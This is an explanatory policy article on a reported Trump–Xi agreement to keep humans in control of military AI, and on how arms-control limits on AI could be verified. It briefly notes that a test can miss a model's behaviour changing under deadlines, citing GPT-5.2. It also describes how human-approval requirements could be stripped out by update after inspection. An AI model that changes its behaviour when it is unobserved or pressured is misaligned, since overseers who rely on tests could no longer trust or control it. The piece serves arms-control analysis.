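Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. They also discussed superintelligence but did not define it, so it is unclear whether they meant all AI, which is how Trump's government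 uses the term.

The next day Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he also described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

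The first promise would apply to a drone choosing which truck to hit, and the United States would have to change its directive, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review. The second would allow such a drone as long as a person had ordered the operation, which is how every army already works. The second is therefore the more likely meaning, if the leaders agreed on either. No written statement from the talks records the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

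Bessent's version is weaker than the Lima statement until someone writes it down. The Lima statement covers less, but it appears in both countries' records. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What inspectors could check

Rivals will hesitate to accept real limits unless they can catch each other cheating. Under New START, a treaty that expired in February 2026, Americans and Russians could inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. They could do this because missiles are large, few and hard to move secretly. Military software has none of these properties. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs human approval for each attack, then remove that requirement with an update after they left. It could also hide a forbidden model on a disk.

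The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme behind civilian laboratories. Outsiders did not fully understand the programme until scientists defected around 1990. Military AI work could be hidden in a similar way, because the same computers and engineers can do civilian and military work.

Some limits would nevertheless be easier to check than others.

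| What to check | How a rival could check it | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and visits | Which models run there, and for whom |
| Tests of a model | Both sides watch the test and record a digital fingerprint of the files | Whether troops use that version |
| Nuclear command procedures | Exchanges of written rules and demonstrations of drills | Software inside secret warning centres |
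| Behaviour of drones and ships | Observation at sea and in the air | Whether a person or a program is in control |

Data centres are the easiest to find, and limits on them could slow the training of frontier models but would have almost no effect on small drones.

Tests could provide more information about safety. An inspector could confirm that a model was the one both sides had tested by checking its digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the model's file and that changes if even one number in the model does. The check wouldn't reveal how the model worked, but the inspector would need access to the machine where it runs, which few armed forces would allow. The tests are also immature. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that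 lead to catastrophic escalation. A test can miss behavior such as GPT-5.2's change under deadlines.

Nuclear command is the hardest area to inspect, because no state will show a rival how it would order a launch. It may also need inspection the least. A government that secretly let software launch its missiles would endanger itself as well as its enemy, so states have their own reasons to keep a promise not to do this. That is less true of warning systems, where a state might accept more automation because it feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack.

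Governments can also agree on rules for how their forces behave, since each can observe the other's forces. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other at sea, and neither had to inspect the other's ships to check compliance. A modern version could set a minimum distance that uncrewed vessels must keep from crewed ones, whether a remote operator or software is steering.

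### Agreement now or a secure lead first?

Many American officials would rather secure a lead before accepting limits. Bessent said staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. China has much less compute, so it might offer better terms in a few years. Any pause now would give it time to catch up, and if it secretly cheated on the pause, the United States could lose its lead and gain nothing.

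Negotiating from strength has a good precedent. In 1983 the United States began to place new medium-range missiles in Europe to counter Soviet ones. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks, but four years later both countries agreed to destroy all such missiles, with inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power contributed at least as much to the agreement as the missiles did, so the case doesn't prove that pressure works by itself.

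The opposing argument is that a lead may never be secure, and that waiting can lose the best chance to limit a weapon. Around 1970 the United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, each with its own target, and it did not press for a ban because it wanted to keep that advantage. The Soviet Union had the technology within a few years and put it on larger missiles, which threatened American missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had helped run the policy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

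The country that is ahead also has more to offer early on, because giving up a system becomes much harder once its armed forces have built plans, budgets and careers around it. A rival that expects to negotiate only after it has lost has a strong reason to race.

The strength of each argument depends on the limit. A cap on the size of training runs would reduce the leader's advantage and would need inspections that don't yet exist, so American caution about it is reasonable. Neither side would lose a lead by keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, answering an incident line or keeping drones away from warships. Bessent said that the human-control agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, the two governments can put it in writing without waiting for the race to be settled.
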